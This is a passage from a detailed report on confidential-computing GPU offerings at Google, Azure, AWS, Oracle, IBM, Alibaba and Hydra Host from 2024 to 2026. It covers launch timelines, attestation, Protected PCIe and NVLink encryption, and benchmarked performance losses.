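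*Privacy-preserving Confidential Computing now on even more machines and services* (Young and Kolga, 2025) described the machines as "available in preview" on 27 January 2025, but included a link for customers to sign up to try them. CENSUS, which tested the machines, called this preview private. Google's release notes omit this stage and list the preview only from 25 April. *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI* (Lugani and Haridas, 2025) publicized the preview again in May, this time without asking readers to sign up.

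*Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, shows how limited access affected one customer. The customer had picked the right machine type in a supported region, had enough GPU quota and had turned on Google's confidential computing service. The request to create the machine still failed because the "experiment flag" for confidential GPUs was not enabled for the customer's project. Only Google could enable the flag, and the customer had to ask on the forum whether there was a form to request it.

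The customer called the machine a preview feature, so the post was probably written before the general release. If it was written after 25 April 2025, Google was still restricting access during the supposedly public preview.

A partner's announcement added to the confusion. On 27 March 2025, Huang (2025) announced the "availability" of the machines for Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, in *Ubuntu Confidential VMs Now Available on Google Cloud A3*. Interested readers had to contact Canonical, and the public preview was still a month away. Huang also describes the processor as an AMD chip with SEV-SNP, but Google's A3 has an Intel chip with TDX. Anyone who treated the post as the launch would date the machine four months too early.

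The public preview lasted 97 days. Approved customers could test the machine from October 2024, nine to ten months before they could use it in production. Azure's preview, which also required sign-up, had lasted about as long.

### What Google's customers could rent

Google first promised H100s with Protected PCIe, the mode for servers with eight GPUs, but the machine it launched has one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Azure's has 94 GB, so it can hold some models that Google's cannot. Llama 2 70B, for example, needs about 84 GB at 8-bit precision, including the 20% allowance used earlier.

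At launch, Google Cloud offered the machine in one zone each in Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands. By then, its TDX machines without GPUs were available in 21 zones across ten regions, up from nine zones in three. So processors with TDX were not scarce across Google's cloud, though few may have been in servers that also held H100s.

The terms of rental are a bigger restriction than the location. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, a guide from the summer of 2026, allows only two ways of renting the machine:

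- Spot machines run on spare capacity, and Google can take them back at any time.
- With flex-start, the customer asks for a machine for a period of between ten minutes and seven days. Google supplies one when it can and deletes it when the period ends.

Customers cannot rent the machine on ordinary on-demand terms or reserve capacity. That might not matter to a company with a week's worth of recordings to transcribe, but a hospital that wanted a private assistant running all year would have to replace its flex-start machine at least once a week. Its main problem would be that Google might have no machine free when the old one expired. Reloading the model would take little time, since even 80 GB of weights would reach the GPU in about 20 seconds at about 4 GB per second.

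Google Cloud kept these limits in a later version of the guide, but customers can reserve its newer confidential G4 machine or rent it on demand, so confidential mode itself does not require the limits. Google has not explained them. It may have had too few suitable H100 servers to promise anyone a permanent one.

Google's managed Kubernetes service has supported the confidential H100 machines since the same day in July 2025. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* lists similar conditions. Each server in the customer's cluster can have only one H100, and the customer needs a quota for GPUs that Google may reclaim. Programs cannot share a GPU when Google's software chooses the machines.

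Google advertised that most AI programs would need no code changes. After creating the virtual machine, the customer's administrator still has to install NVIDIA's driver, turn on the Linux cryptographic functions the driver uses for its secure connection to the GPU, set the driver to stay loaded and restart the machine. When Google needs to service the host, it stops the virtual machine instead of moving it to another server.

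In October 2024, Young and Lugani wrote that Google also charged extra for confidential virtual machines, for each virtual processor and each gigabyte of memory. Microsoft had announced a year earlier that it charged nothing extra for its own.

### Confidential Space

Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on both sets of patient records. If one of them rents a confidential H100 machine, Google cannot read the records, but that hospital's administrators can log in and might read the other hospital's data. Google's Confidential Space is meant to prevent this by running an approved program on a confidential virtual machine that shuts out both Google and the person who started it. Each hospital can require evidence that the approved program is running before letting it decrypt the hospital's records.

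The service gained GPU support later than the virtual machines it runs on did. In January 2025 it had just begun a preview with TDX; before that, it worked only with AMD's SEV. Lugani and Haridas announced in May that the TDX version was generally available and that a preview with H100s was coming soon. That preview had started by the time Google launched the confidential H100 machine.

According to its *Confidential Space release notes*, Google Cloud made Confidential Space with the H100 generally available on 29 April 2026, nine months after the H100 machine itself. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced it to a wider audience on 23 June in the blog post *Verifiable, private AI*, when customers could already use it.

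Google reported a fault within a week of the release. Some customers who started a program with an H100 attached received an error message stating that the service did not support installing the GPU driver. Google advised them to restart the virtual machine.

Lugani and Narjala also announced that Intel's attestation service was generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space. The two hospitals could have Intel instead of Google check whether the environment was genuine.

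### Amazon's Nitro

AWS had ordinary H100 machines on general sale in July 2023, before Azure and Google, but it does not appear to have offered NVIDIA's confidential mode on them. AWS uses the term "confidential computing" for Nitro, its own system for separating virtual machines from one another and from Amazon's staff.

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by two AWS employees, describes Nitro as custom chips and a small hypervisor that together give operators no access by default. The chips take over much of the work that host software does in other clouds. Amazon employees are meant to have no way to log in to the server and read a customer's memory. AWS launched Nitro in 2017, according to a company timeline (AWS, 2026), so this protection was in place when its first H100 machines went on sale.

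Nitro and NVIDIA's confidential mode differ mainly in whom the customer has to trust. On Azure and Google Cloud, the customer relies on the chip makers to keep a model's weights secret, even from a malicious hypervisor. On AWS, the Nitro hypervisor helps protect the weights. If Amazon replaced it with an altered version, by choice or under a government order, the H100 itself would not protect the weights, because its confidential mode is off.

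The evidence also comes from a different source, Amazon's Nitro security module. AWS (2025) made attestation generally available for its ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs, on 23 September 2025. The customer first builds a machine image, a complete copy of the operating system and programs, in a form that AWS can measure. When the virtual machine starts, the Nitro module records measurements of the software and signs them. Amazon's key service can release the key to the model only if the measurements match the approved image.

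This lets a company confirm that its own administrators have not changed the image or left themselves a way in. It gives much weaker protection against Amazon, which makes the security module that signs the evidence. Google's attestation for machines with plain SEV has a similar weakness.

Before September 2025, AWS customers could get this kind of evidence from Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments with no outside network connection that AWS introduced in 2020. The talk presented the new feature as bringing enclave-like protection to machines with GPUs. H100 customers at AWS thus had isolation from the start but waited 26 months for a way to verify what their machines were running.

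AWS has tried to give customers other reasons to trust Nitro. NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed Amazon's claims about it in 2023. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a mathematical proof that it isolates virtual machines from each other. The proof makes an exploitable bug in that component much less likely, but customers still have to trust Amazon that its servers run the proven code.

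This may be a reasonable tradeoff for many customers. Nitro does not require the driver to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU, so it should avoid the slow transfers of confidential mode. It also does not limit a virtual machine to one GPU. A company that mainly fears hackers, other tenants or a rogue employee could find it sufficient. A company that must show a regulator that Amazon itself cannot read its data would have a harder time doing so.

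AWS still promotes Nitro in this way. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, gave a keynote on 1 December 2026, the day AWS made machines with NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs generally available (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). He named "enhanced security through Nitro" among the reasons to run NVIDIA's GPUs on AWS (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). More than three years after its H100 launch, AWS still does not offer NVIDIA's confidential mode. This looks like a decision, so counting it as an unusually long delay would be misleading.

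### Oracle, IBM and Alibaba Cloud

| Provider | Machines with a data center GPU | Confidential virtual machines | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Whole servers with eight H100s | AMD SEV | None listed |
| IBM | H100 machines from October 2024 | Intel TDX, in beta from January 2025 | None announced |
| Alibaba Cloud | One to eight GPUs with 96 GB each | Intel TDX | One or eight GPUs, in Beijing |

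Oracle's H100 product was bare metal, meaning that the customer rents a whole physical server with no cloud hypervisor. StorageReview's *OCI Compute BM.GPU.H100.8 Brings 8 NVIDIA H100 GPUs to the Cloud* lists two 56-core Intel Xeons in each server. But according to Oracle's *Confidential Computing*, confidential computing is available only on certain machines with AMD processors, none of which has a GPU. Oracle's confidential virtual machines use plain SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering.

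Oracle's confidential bare-metal servers use another AMD feature, which encrypts all server memory without software changes. This protects the data if someone steals a memory module, but it does not separate a virtual machine from the host. Canonical's *Enable confidential computing* still listed only these two technologies for Oracle in August 2026.

Even with full control of an H100 server, an Oracle customer probably could not have set up confidential mode without Oracle's help. The server's processors appear to be fourth-generation Xeons, and Intel enabled TDX only on special versions of that generation.

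Intel named IBM and Google among the clouds for TDX's debut in January 2023. Two years later, on 16 January 2025, *Run IBM Cloud Virtual Servers in an encrypted enclave* (Veramonti, 2025) invited customers to try a free beta. IBM had made ordinary H100 machines available on 1 October 2024, according to *Nvidia H100s GPUs Available on IBM Cloud for AI and HPC* (insideHPC, 2024).

By October 2025, IBM (2025) was selling TDX machines in Washington, DC and Frankfurt from $115 a month. It cited customers who trained and ran AI models on these machines to protect their data and algorithms, but it did not mention GPUs. A company could run a small model on the machine's CPU, but for a large language model it would have had to choose between confidentiality and a fast GPU.

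Alibaba Cloud went further than either, with gn8v-tee machines that combine TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode and come with one GPU or eight. Alibaba Cloud does not name the GPU, but it lists 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second. Those figures fit the H100 less well than NVIDIA's H20, a less powerful relative made for the Chinese market.

The launch date of Alibaba Cloud's machines is also uncertain. *Build a secure LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance* was published no later than 25 September 2025, and the company's set-up guide uses an operating-system image from January 2025. The machines probably launched between those dates, possibly before Google's general release.

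Alibaba Cloud's set-up guide, *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, describes how to create the machine in a single Beijing zone, using the normal web console or a command. But in its list of machine types, Alibaba tells customers to contact a sales representative. Customers may therefore be able to start the machines themselves only after Alibaba approves their account, which would place the product between self-service and a negotiated contract.

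According to Alibaba's guide, the operating system by default sets aside 6% of the virtual machine's memory, up to 1 GiB, for bounce buffers. On an eight-GPU machine, a few extra disks or network connections can use up this memory and prevent the machine from starting. Customers have to enlarge the area to 8 GB before they attach more.

Under Alibaba's attestation instructions, the customer downloads NVIDIA's checking software from Alibaba's own server and looks for revoked certificates through Alibaba's copy of the status service. A dishonest operator could therefore supply altered software. The sample run also turns off the nonce for the revocation check, which would let the operator repeat an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate, for as long as that answer remained valid. A careful customer would get the software from NVIDIA and check the evidence on a computer outside Alibaba's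 cloud.

### Renting the whole server

Anyone who controlled an entire server could in principle use confidential mode before the large clouds offered it. NVIDIA's supported software was ready in February 2024, seven months before Azure's confidential GPU machine. A small provider with one type of server could set up that software on a few machines without making it work across a worldwide cloud.

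The set-up requires control of the host. In a Lenovo Press guide for Intel servers, the administrator first changes the motherboard firmware settings to turn on the security feature that TDX uses for attestation and remove a limit on memory addresses. The administrator then downloads NVIDIA's GPU management tool and Canonical's TDX package, which has a setting for the H100, and configures the host. Someone renting an ordinary virtual machine cannot do any of this, because the cloud provider controls the firmware and the host.

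Whole-server rental also suits NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, which requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. A cloud following that design could not divide an eight-GPU server among several customers or use half of it for non-confidential work. A bare-metal provider loses nothing by following it, because it already rents the whole server to one customer.

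Hydra Host rents out servers from several manufacturers with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode already configured, according to *Confidential Metal*, a product page updated on 16 April 2026. The company estimates that the firmware set-up would otherwise take days of manual work. Customers start the servers through Hydra's control panel, so the offer is closer to self-service than to a negotiated contract. Hydra puts the slowdown at 4 to 8% for a model in steady use, but does not describe the test or name the GPU.

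Hydra describes itself as the first of the newer, specialized GPU clouds to offer confidential bare metal on servers from all the main manufacturers. Its page dates from 19 months after Azure's launch and almost nine months after Google's. If the claim is correct, the timing suggests that small providers made little use of their head start.

Hydra also advertises that its servers have no hypervisor. TDX protects virtual machines and needs a hypervisor to start them, so this can only mean that Hydra doesn't run one and the customer has to install and maintain it. A company that needs a single GPU would also have to rent a whole server, which often has eight, so renting this way makes most sense for businesses that serve large models or many users.

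Hydra's staff can still reach a rented server's management controller. On an H100 server, that controller can change the GPU's confidential setting, so the customer needs to check the GPU's attestation report before loading a model. People in the data center can also touch the hardware, which exposes the customer to physical attacks such as TEE.Fail.

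## From one confidential GPU to eight, 2024 to 2026

On Azure and Google Cloud, a confidential H100 machine has one GPU, which is not enough for the largest open models. NVIDIA did not fully support several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine until early 2025. The first version left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, and encryption came only with the next generation, Blackwell, around the end of 2025. Tests of confidential mode have measured slowdowns from almost zero to about 40%, depending mostly on the workload and the software that runs the model.

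### Models too large for one GPU

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is an open model with 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 397 GB. Five H100s have 400 GB of memory in total, which would leave only 3 GB for all the conversations the model is handling. With the 20% allowance used earlier for Azure's machine, the model needs about 476 GB, or six H100s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need 794 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s.

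The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters to produce each token, but the selection changes from token to token. A company that kept most of the weights in main memory would therefore have to keep fetching different ones. At the H100's confidential transfer speed of about 4 GB per second, fetching 17 GB would take more than four seconds. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would shrink them to about 199 GB, which would still require three H100s.

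The usual solution is to split a model over several GPUs, but NVIDIA's first supported software ruled this out. In February 2024, NVIDIA warned that giving a confidential virtual machine more than one GPU would have unpredictable results. According to NVIDIA's guide for operators (2025), the functions that let one GPU use another's memory return an error in single-GPU mode.

### Protected PCIe

Protected PCIe was NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s. Some customers were probably testing it by October 2024, when NVIDIA's attestation service gained stable support for checking several GPUs together, but it is unclear when trials began. NVIDIA announced general availability with CUDA 12.8 and the 570 series of its driver. The supported software probably arrived in February 2025, since the document history in Nertney (2026), *Deployment Guide for Confidential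 Computing*, dates the first multi-GPU instructions to 25 February. The announcement probably followed in spring, since it lists Ubuntu 25.04, which came out that April. Both dates would be about a year after the equivalent steps for a single H100.

Protected PCIe works as follows:

1. The host puts all eight GPUs and the server's four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic, into Protected PCIe mode.
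2. It assigns all twelve devices to one confidential virtual machine by passthrough.
3. The driver in the virtual machine encrypts everything it exchanges with the GPUs, using bounce buffers as it does for a single GPU.
4. A verifier checks signed reports from both the GPUs and the switches.
5. The customer loads the model, and the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption.

The switches need checking because they handle the GPUs' traffic in readable form. A switch with altered firmware could presumably copy it.

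NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. The H100's NVLink apparently has no encryption hardware of its own, so the GPUs would have had to encrypt the data some slower way before sending it. This would have slowed down models split across several GPUs, because those GPUs communicate constantly. The software often gives each GPU a slice of every layer. Each GPU calculates part of the layer's result, and the GPUs add their parts together over NVLink before starting the next layer.

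An operator who controls only the host's software should not be able to see this traffic, because the switches belong to the customer's virtual machine and the customer has checked them. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that someone with physical access could still read the data, but lists several obstacles. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so equipment for decoding it is probably harder to get than equipment for decoding PCIe. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and probing might slow or corrupt the traffic enough for the customer to notice.

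A successful attacker would see intermediate results calculated from the customer's prompts and the model's answers, and could perhaps reconstruct some of the text. The weights are less exposed, since each GPU can receive its own slice over encrypted PCIe. They would cross NVLink unencrypted only if the software loaded them onto one GPU and copied them to the others. Training is riskier because the GPUs repeatedly exchange weight updates.

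This is weaker protection than NVIDIA aims for elsewhere. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists preventing data leaks through devices that tap PCIe or main memory among NVIDIA's goals. Protected PCIe guards against such taps on PCIe but not on NVLink. According to the forum reply, this was an explicit tradeoff between performance and security, made to meet customer demand. A company that mainly fears an intruder in the hypervisor might accept it readily, while one that fears the operator's own technicians would have more reason to wait for Blackwell.

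NVIDIA also limited the mode to air-cooled machines and required all eight GPUs to go to the same virtual machine, so a customer who needed six still had to take eight. A fault in QEMU made the host need twice as much main memory as it gave to its virtual machines, so a server with 2 TB could offer only 1 TB. QEMU 10.1 fixed this, and Ubuntu first included the fix in version 25.10.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

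Blackwell's NVLink has hardware that encrypts and decrypts data at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. An attacker who tapped the link would therefore get only ciphertext.

The hardware was again ready before the software. On 14 August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs could share a confidential virtual machine over encrypted NVLink. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the forum thread had tried to start a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear. The reply was to wait for an upcoming release.

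A later post in the thread reports eight B200s, which are data center Blackwell GPUs, working with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. NVIDIA updated its Blackwell deployment guide on 7 January 2026. The April edition lists confidential mode with several B200s, and its only recorded change since January was to terminology. NVIDIA therefore probably added support between August 2025 and early January 2026, within about five months of the notes that ruled it out.

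On Hopper, the host hands control of the switches to the customer's virtual machine, but Nertney's instructions for Blackwell leave control with the host. The host configures the switches through a program called Fabric Manager, although the program can also run inside a virtual machine. Host control is probably acceptable because the switches now carry only encrypted data.

The encryption slows the link. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on four B200s. Simple copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their speed. When the GPUs added their results together, throughput fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 16%, though the paper reports about 10%. Very small messages slowed the most, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

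### What programs cannot do

Some programs that run on an ordinary GPU fail or slow down in confidential mode. The table lists the restrictions from NVIDIA's 2025 documents that are most likely to affect customers, along with any later information about them.

| Restriction in 2025 | What it breaks | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell GPU per virtual machine | Models too large for one GPU | Lifted for the B200 by January 2026 |
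| No GPUDirect RDMA | Fast transfers between GPUs in different servers | Still blocked in June 2026 |
| No host memory registration | Programs that let the GPU read memory they have already set aside | No direct access in June 2026 |
| No key replacement in Protected PCIe or on Blackwell | Services that must run for months without a restart | Already possible on a single Hopper GPU |
| No CUDA IPC in Protected PCIe | Sharing GPU memory between separate programs | Worked on eight B200s in 2026 |
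| No NVSwitch multicast | Faster ways of combining results from several GPUs | Still blocked in June 2026 |
| Unreliable CUDA event timing | Software that times several routines and picks the fastest | Unchanged, but some software now uses another clock |
| No Multi-Process Service or Multi-Instance GPU | Two ways of sharing one GPU between programs or users | Unsupported in autumn 2025 |

GPUDirect RDMA probably matters most to companies with very large models. It lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so a GPU in one server can send data straight to a GPU in another. Without it, the data has to pass through the CPU in both servers, taking the slow encrypted route between CPU and GPU each time. Confidential training on many servers would be much slower. So would services that use one group of servers to read prompts and another to write the answers, because they move a lot of intermediate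 data between the groups.

A program that has loaded a file into main memory can normally register that memory so the GPU can read it in place. In confidential mode, host memory registration returns an error even on one GPU, and a program that does not handle the error may stop. The February 2024 release did not support pinned memory at all. By autumn 2025 programs could request new pinned memory, but NVIDIA's guide indicates that the driver still moves the data between CPU and GPU itself, so they do not get the speed pinned memory normally provides.

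Key replacement has improved only partly. In its August 2025 notes, NVIDIA told users to replace their keys often in the modes that supported it, but apparently only single Hopper GPUs did. Protected PCIe still needed the same restarts as the first H100 release, and each restart meant reloading a model that might fill hundreds of gigabytes.

NVIDIA has relaxed two other limits. It used to give a fixed maximum of 18 CUDA contexts, but now says the maximum depends on the GPU and the system. In August 2025 it introduced support for several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. A cloud could then divide an eight-GPU server among eight confidential customers, although NVIDIA's separate design for confidential containers still does not allow this.

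Software updates alone may not remove the remaining limits on memory access. The CPU and GPU need to support TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device as trusted. For transfers between servers, the network card needs to support it too. A trusted device can then read the virtual machine's private memory over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for this, but in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for a system like theirs.

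### Measured slowdowns

Hande reported that Microsoft's tests of the Azure machine showed little overhead for most models but more for small ones. Zhu and colleagues studied Hopper GPUs in 2024 and found that transfers between the CPU and GPU were an important source of delay. In 2025, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues had three models take turns on an H100 and showed how much delay those transfers can add.

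In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a steadier workload on Google's machine type with one H100. They ran one model at a time, with confidential mode on and off, and sent requests at a fixed rate. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these are percentages of the throughput with confidential mode on. As percentages of the throughput with it off, which is how most people would read a drop, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

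With confidential mode on, the average wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. But if the paper's units are right, the waits were already 280 and 395 seconds with it off. The test sent Mistral ten requests per second, while in another test the GPU completed only about 1.5 per second at best. Most of the wait was therefore probably time in a queue, so these percentages are weak evidence about delays on a service with spare capacity.

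In the second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. With Qwen, the confidential machine reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. The ordinary machine kept improving up to 40 simultaneous requests, where it reached 1.01 per second. A company that tested only light loads could therefore buy too few GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai used one server with eight B200s and an Intel processor. They compared runs with the same disks and GPUs, changing only the confidential settings, and restarted the system between runs. An early run without a restart showed a 16% slowdown for a workload that actually slowed by 2%.

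NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for Qwen3.5-397B on a server with B300s, a later Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA varied the prompt length and ran between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

The table converts the main results to the share of ordinary throughput lost in confidential mode.

| Study | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters taking turns | 31–41% |
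| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
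| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 12% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, modified software | 1–7.5% |

### Why the results differ

Much of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from a fixed delay each time the CPU sends it a small program, called a kernel. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that sending a kernel took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds hardly matter if the kernel runs for a long time, but they add up when a model needs many short ones.

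Their test used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Without confidential mode, vLLM took 4.51 milliseconds to produce one more token for each of eight simultaneous conversations. It sent work to the GPU about 185 times during those 4.51 milliseconds, so at about 12 microseconds extra each time, confidential mode should have added about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, which reduced throughput by a third.

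With more conversations in each batch, the GPU has more calculation to do per step, but the added time stays about the same. Asad and Grunseid expect the added time in this example to fall from 50% of the ordinary step time to about 15% at the batch sizes busy services use. A larger model has a similar effect if it needs more calculation per token, which fits Microsoft's finding that small models lost more performance on Azure.

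Wang and colleagues instead found that the larger model lost more. A possible explanation is that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Mistral uses all 7 billion. The GPU then does less calculation per token for Qwen, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long each step took, so their data cannot confirm this.

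Serving software can avoid much of the overhead by recording a sequence of kernels and sending it to the GPU as one unit, called a CUDA graph. In an artificial test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph but only 4% longer with one. Real software usually cannot record the whole step, so it avoids less of the overhead.

The 34 to 39% loss for Qwen3-8B had a different cause. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, the program had to wait for each copy to finish, which left the GPU idle between steps. Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate worker and making some smaller changes. This fix was not yet standard by mid-2026, so two companies with identical GPUs could get very different results.

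The penalty grows when more data moves between the CPU and GPU, as in the tests where models took turns. The B200 transfers about 10 GB per second in confidential mode. Extra CPU threads do not help, because each GPU's encrypted connection uses only about one processor core. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to about half their single-thread speed.

When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them causes a slowdown that better software cannot entirely remove. The GPUs send a lot of data over NVLink while processing the prompt, which they do all at once, but little while producing the answer one token at a time. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens. This is why MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost 14% of its performance with 256-token answers but only about 3% with 2,048-token ones.

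Using fewer GPUs can help. On four B200s, the same model lost only 1.5% with the longer answers and kept 94% of the throughput it had on eight. Training has no easy remedy, because the GPUs must keep exchanging corrections. The 12% loss in the table rose to 19% when Asad and Grunseid trained the model at 8 bits, which sped up the calculations but not the communication.

### Testing the 98% claim

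NVIDIA advertises confidential performance of "up to 98%" of normal. Its own results support the literal claim, but 98% is close to the best case. Of its 14 tests, one reached 99%, another reached 98%, and the other 12 fell below that. The median across all 14 was 96.5%, and the lowest result was 92.5%.

The tests also used favorable conditions. NVIDIA ran a version of SGLang with additions for confidential mode, and all the answers were 1,024 tokens long, so short answers did not pull the average down. It ran the ordinary machine without an optional SGLang setting for memory shared between GPUs. If that setting speeds up a customer's ordinary service but does not work in confidential mode, the customer will see a larger gap. NVIDIA listed the wait for the first token as one of its measurements but left it out of the results table.

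Asad and Grunseid's results support the claim that a well-tuned Blackwell server can stay within a few percent of normal speed, but the same hardware fell to 86% with short answers and to about 61% with unmodified software on one GPU. The claim fits the H100 less well. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-rate test, both models ran at 82 to 85% of normal speed, and the researchers advise companies with similar machines to plan initially for 15 to 25% more capacity.

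## Confidential computing on Blackwell and Rubin cloud machines, 2025 to December 2026

Few customers could rent a Blackwell server like the ones in those tests. As of December 2026, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud did not appear to offer any machine with several Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google had one confidential Blackwell machine on general sale, the G4, with a single RTX PRO 6000, a smaller GPU than the B200. It became generally available on 7 August 2026, nine and a half months after the ordinary version. That delay was shorter than the roughly 22 months Google's customers had waited for a confidential H100. AWS began selling machines with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, on 1 December 2026, apparently without NVIDIA's confidential mode.

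### Software ahead of the clouds

The table compares ordinary launches with confidential ones. GB200 and GB300 are rack-scale systems in which 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs work as one computer.

| GPU | Ordinary cloud machine | NVIDIA's confidential software | Confidential machine at AWS, Azure or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | On general sale at AWS from May 2025 | August 2025 for one GPU; by January 2026 for several | None |
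| RTX PRO 6000 | On general sale at Google from 20 October 2025 | August 2025 | Google: preview 16 June 2026, general availability 7 August 2026 |
| GB200 rack | On general sale at CoreWeave from February 2025 | Announced October 2026 | None |
| GB300 rack | In use at Google by April 2026 | Announced October 2026 | Planned at Google |
| Rubin | On general sale at AWS from 1 December 2026; due at Google in November | Announced October 2026 for servers with eight GPUs and Intel or AMD processors | None |

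NVIDIA released supported software for confidential computing faster for Blackwell than for the H100. The H100 software came about seven months after AWS put the ordinary H100 on general sale. For the B200, the gap was about three months. In August 2025, NVIDIA described confidential mode on a single B200 as "General Availability (GA) level".

Software for confidential computing on a single B200 was of little use to the three large clouds, because they generally sell the B200 in servers of eight. Software for several B200s was available by January 2026, but in December 2026 none of the three yet offered a confidential B200 machine.

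The gap between available hardware and confidential machines is easiest to document at Google, which rents out B200s in its A4 machines, GB200 racks as A4X and GB300 racks as A4X Max. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed only two machine types with confidential GPUs, the H100 machine from 2025 and the G4. In March 2026, Azure still offered confidential GPUs only in its H100 machine. AWS relies on Nitro instead.

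NVIDIA added confidential computing support for the RTX PRO 6000 in August 2025. Google made the ordinary G4, which uses that GPU, generally available in October, as C# Corner's *Google Cloud Launches G4 VMs Powered by NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* (2025) reported. If NVIDIA's software had been the only obstacle, Google could have launched the confidential version at the same time.

### What a confidential G4 provides

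NVIDIA announced the preview at Google's annual conference in April 2026 and called it the first confidential computing offering with Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. That claim is hard to check because Hydra Host was already renting out whole servers with confidential mode configured, but did not name the GPU.

Google Cloud dates the G4 preview from 16 June, two months after NVIDIA's announcement. The confidential H100 had a similar gap between its announced preview and the one in Google's release notes, and customers needed Google's approval at first. The G4 reached general availability 52 days after its listed preview began, compared with 97 days for the H100.

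Each confidential G4 has one GPU with 96 GB of memory. With the 20% allowance used earlier, that is enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters at 16 bits or 80 billion at 8 bits. At 8 bits, Llama 2 70B would fit on this GPU but not on Google's 80 GB H100. However, the G4's RTX PRO 6000 reads its memory at about 1.6 TB per second, roughly half the H100's speed, so it would usually produce answers more slowly.

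The ordinary G4 comes with up to eight GPUs, but a confidential G4 is limited to one. Customers who need more cannot join machines together, because Google does not support running a single workload across a cluster of confidential GPU machines.

The H100 relies on its package to protect its memory, but the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. In confidential mode, the RTX PRO 6000 therefore encrypts the data it exchanges with those chips.

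The confidential G4's main advantage is its availability. Google offers the confidential H100 in three zones, and only on spare capacity or for up to a week at a time. Customers can rent the confidential G4 on demand or reserve it in 36 zones across 19 regions. Lugani and Narjala write that the confidential version is available everywhere the ordinary G4 is. A hospital that has to keep patient data in Germany can use it in Google's Berlin region, while Azure has no confidential GPU in the country.

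According to Google Cloud's set-up guide, customers pay a Google surcharge for confidential computing and an NVIDIA license fee after general availability, but neither charge applied during the preview.

### SEV where one would expect SEV-SNP

On AMD servers, NVIDIA's H100 software required SEV-SNP, the version of AMD's protection that defends against a malicious hypervisor. Google's G4 has AMD's recent Turin processor but uses plain SEV.

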